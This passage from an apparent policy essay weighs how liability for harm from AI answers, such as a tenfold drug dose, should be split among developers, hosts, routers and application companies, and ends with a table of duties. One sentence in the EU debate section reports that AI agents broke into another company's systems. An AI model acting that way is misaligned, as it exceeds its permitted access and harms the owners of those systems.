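Ramakrishnan would instead rely mainly on negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that already clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. It also covers harm that product liability may miss from stolen models, many open-weight releases and a developer's internal use of its own AI.

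Negligence can be expensive to prove, so Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model had clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took care. In a chain of companies, even an error that looks like a clear malfunction, such as a tenfold dose, doesn't by itself show that the model malfunctioned, because the host or the router may have caused it.

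Ramakrishnan also wants courts to extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm. At present, a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may have no remedy in negligence law. Under the proposal, developers would have to take care not to release agents whose actions would be torts or crimes if a person did them. This duty fits less well when an agent mistakenly sends someone's savings to the wrong account. Ramakrishnan's alternative, a duty based on what people can clearly expect of a safe model, would probably cover that mistake.

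### The intermediary answers

A router's operator decides which model and host handle each question, and it can correct a bad choice for all its customers at once. If responsibility should go to whoever controls a risk and can reduce it, the operator should answer for the router's choices.

This position has mostly indirect support. It fits Teichmann's four principles. Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in lawsuits over AI and social media algorithms, argues that responsibility should follow human decisions. Hilbert divides an AI system into five layers: its objective, its training, its deployment, the user's request and the oversight of its use. At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the blame the decision-maker deserves. The more specific the decision was to the harmful output, the greater the decision-maker's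 responsibility.

Hilbert has no separate layer for routing, but choosing a model for a question looks like part of deployment. In one of Hilbert's examples, a chatbot is asked about a school shooting, then about a particular school's map and nearby gun shops. It fails to connect the requests because its designer made it discard earlier turns. Hilbert places the responsibility mainly on that designer and less on the model's developer. A router has a similar fault if it rates each message separately and so misses that the patient is a toddler.

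However, a router knows much less than the app company about how people will use an answer. The same sentence about a drug dose may go to a pharmacist, a novelist or a worried parent. If the operator had to guard against every use, poetry apps would again bear the burden of safeguards meant for health apps.

Heavy liability could also lead operators to leave the choice of model to customers. An operator could give each customer a list of 400 models, make the customer pick one, and then deny responsibility for the choice. Without the operator's data on models and hosts, the customer might choose worse. The argument for operator liability is also weak for a relay, which doesn't choose the model, and a relay that runs in sealed hardware can't read the traffic it would have to check.

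A duty limited to the operator's own decisions avoids most of these problems. The operator would answer for sending medical questions to a host it knew was unreliable, but not for failing to guess that a vague question came from a parent.

### The application company answers

The app company is the natural one to answer for the product as a whole, because it chose its suppliers, knows its users and can check every dose for mistakes, whatever their cause.

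Model suppliers largely take this position in their standard contracts, and medical device rules make the device maker responsible for parts it buys. De Chiara and colleagues' results give the position some support where AI is moderately reliable and checking is worthwhile.

But in the same model, if only the app company has to pay and it can't see how careful its suppliers are, the suppliers have little reason to take more care. A start-up can't inspect a host's machines or negotiate with a large developer. It may also have too little money to compensate anyone.

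Supporters could reply that an app company that can't check medical advice is free not to offer it. Like the business case for disclaimers, that reply works only for risks the company can see.

### All answer jointly and settle among themselves

The argument for joint liability is that an injured user should be able to collect full damages from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves, as under the EU's new product liability rules. Several companies may have contributed to one wrong dose, and often nobody can separate their contributions. The user can't investigate a chain of companies, while the companies have contracts, records and lawyers.

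Hilbert supports joint liability where the contributions can't be separated, and otherwise prefers to divide the damages according to each company's share of responsibility.

The companies in a chain could also agree in advance that whoever can prevent an error most cheaply will do so, but they rarely negotiate, and some have no contract with each other. De Chiara and colleagues doubt that detailed contracts would work even between one developer and one professional, partly because it is hard to prove whether anyone checked the AI.

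Joint liability can also be hard on a company that was only slightly at fault. A developer with a 20% share of a €200,000 loss would normally pay €40,000. If the app company has only €50,000 and the router has disappeared, the developer pays €150,000. This compensates the patient in full, but it may lead wealthy developers to avoid small customers.

Hilbert points to other ways of sharing the cost. US law on polluted land can make each contributor liable for a share of the clean-up, and a contributor that claims to owe less must prove it. For vaccine injuries, a tax on every dose pays into a fund, and about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

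A similar fund could help people injured by AI when nobody can tell which company failed. A levy of one cent per million tokens on OpenRouter's ten most-used models would have raised about $1.5 million a week in early December. But a flat levy costs a careful company as much as a careless one, so it would compensate victims without making anyone safer. Hilbert sees such funds as a supplement to fault-based liability.

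### Whoever cannot show the record answers by default

This position would make missing evidence count against the company that should have kept it.

1. The companies in the chain have the evidence, and the injured person doesn't.
2. Keeping a record of one's own work usually costs far less than reconstructing it later.
3. If missing records help the defendant, careless companies will keep as few as possible.
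4. A company that can't show what its part of the system did should therefore answer for the harm.

No source discussed here proposes this exact rule for routers, but several propose similar ones. Hilbert would presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could rebut this presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Ramakrishnan's stronger malfunction rule would also require the company to prove that it took care. The new EU rules already presume a defect if a defendant withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose.

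Chaturvedi and colleagues give a reason to keep records that does not depend on compensation. They distinguish accountability, which includes having to explain what happened, from liability, and describe liability without accountability as "punishment without proof". They found that companies often deploy these systems without a traceable record of how an answer was produced, a named person responsible for it, or a way for those affected to have it corrected.

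The rule could conflict with privacy, because a host that deletes medical questions to protect patients would lose every case in which it needed them as evidence. To avoid this, the rule could let hosts submit signed codes of the kind Guan proposes, with proof of the model and settings, instead of the patient's words. Records can also be false, so the rule would have to let the injured person challenge them.

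Ramakrishnan warns more generally that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because their findings may later help the people who sue them. A default rule would counter this incentive for any record the law required in advance. A developer that had to produce dosage tests, for example, couldn't improve its position by never running them. But nobody can specify tests in advance for an undiscovered danger. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan concludes that government experts or independent outsiders should be able to check how developers investigate risks before anyone gets hurt.

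### Companies that cannot pay, repeated checks and shifted blame

All of these positions assume that the company held responsible can be found and has money to pay. The anonymous operators of unofficial services are hard to find, and an injured person who wins a default judgment against an unknown operator can't collect money for medical bills.

A small company can also have too little reason to be careful. Suppose a router's operator has $50,000 and faces a 10% chance of causing a $200,000 loss. The expected harm is $20,000, but the operator can expect to lose only $5,000, because it can't pay more than it has. It therefore won't spend $10,000 on a check that would remove the risk, even though the check would prevent twice that much in expected harm.

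Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer charged careless operators more. Another option is to make a company upstream or downstream pay what the operator can't. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 model by Hay and Spier, which suggests that manufacturers should sometimes cover the part of a loss that a product's user can't pay. If a relay is anonymous, the company that bought from it seems a better choice to cover the loss than the developer, which may not know the relay exists. An app company that had to cover its relay's debts would have a strong reason to choose one with a registered name and insurance.

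Making several companies liable can lead all of them to run the same check, but an extra check helps only if it catches mistakes the others miss. In the earlier example, three independent screens that each catch 40% of the remaining loss would reduce it from $100,000 to $60,000, then $36,000, then $21,600. Even the third would save more than its $10,000 cost. If all three used the same faulty dosage table, the second and third would catch nothing new and waste $20,000.

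Companies may also take less care because they expect others to check. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a developer can spend less on accuracy when professionals check the AI's advice better. The paper also examines a rule that makes professionals liable unless they checked the advice. Some professionals would then check only to shift liability to the developer, even when checking wasn't worth the cost.

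Giving each company its own duties in advance makes it harder for them to shift blame. If the router has a duty to stop using a host after repeated warnings, it can't excuse ignoring them by pointing to the app company's missing dosage table, nor can the app company excuse the missing table by blaming the router. A court could count both failures when it divides the damages.

### The European Parliament's split over new liability rules

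In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. According to De Chiara and colleagues, it would have presumed that operators of AI systems were at fault for a broad range of damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and on 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back.

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Testing became a concern after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during the summer. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

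Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" and that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules cover some of the same ground. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

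The split does not follow party lines exactly. In the same debate, Axel Voss, a German conservative, called for an international inspection system with compulsory testing, incident reports and liability requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Kokalari's argument is weakest on compensation, which the AI Act doesn't provide. The new product liability rules provide it for physical injuries, so a patient harmed by a tenfold dose may not gain much from another directive. Someone who loses money because of an AI agent's mistake could gain far more. The speeches that Soares and Stanciuc report were about AI companies in general, and none addressed routers. A new law that used only the AI Act's roles would have the same uncertainty about where intermediaries fit.

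### Candidate duties by company

Different companies can hold different duties, and several can share the same one. Much of the disagreement comes from asking who should answer for everything. The table shows where each duty would fall under the arguments above, which often differs from where it falls under current law or contracts.

| Duty | Who would hold it | Arguments for this placing | What is disputed |
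|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Developer: the model. Host: its own copy. Router or panel operator: its choices or merged answers. Application company: the finished product | One developer's test can serve many buyers, but only the application company can test with its own instructions and users | Who pays to test combinations, and how much testing is practical for a pool of hundreds of models |
| Select | Router operator when its software chooses. Application company when it names a model or limits the pool | Hilbert's principle that responsibility follows decisions | Whether a customer that keeps the default settings has made a choice |
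| Disclose | Developer: known faults. Host: precision and settings. Intermediary: the model and host used. Application company: limits that matter to users | De Chiara and colleagues' finding that visible accuracy lets buyers reward care | How far trade secrets should limit disclosure, and whether liability will discourage developers from looking for faults |
| Log | Each company, for its own step | Injured people can't create this evidence themselves, and each company can record its own work cheaply | How much to keep when users want privacy, and whether a missing log should decide the case |
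| Filter | Developer: dangers common to all uses. Router or panel operator: cheap general screens. Application company: checks specific to its product | Least-cost avoidance, and the application company's knowledge of its users | Which checks overlap, and whether a relay should read traffic at all |
| Notify | Whoever finds a fault tells its suppliers and customers. Intermediaries pass warnings on. Application company tells users | The developer and the application company may not know each other | How certain a company must be before it sends a warning, and whether relays must forward all of them |
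| Withdraw | Developer: a faulty version. Host: a faulty copy. Router operator: a bad model or host from its pool. Application company: the feature | A router operator can protect all its customers at once, and the application company can stop its own product | What evidence justifies removal, and what to do about open-weight copies that nobody can recall |
| Compensate | Application company first. Other companies jointly if their own part failed, with each paying its share in the end | The user knows the application company, and joint liability protects the user if one company can't pay | Whether a company slightly at fault should pay the whole sum, whether fault should matter, and who covers financial loss |
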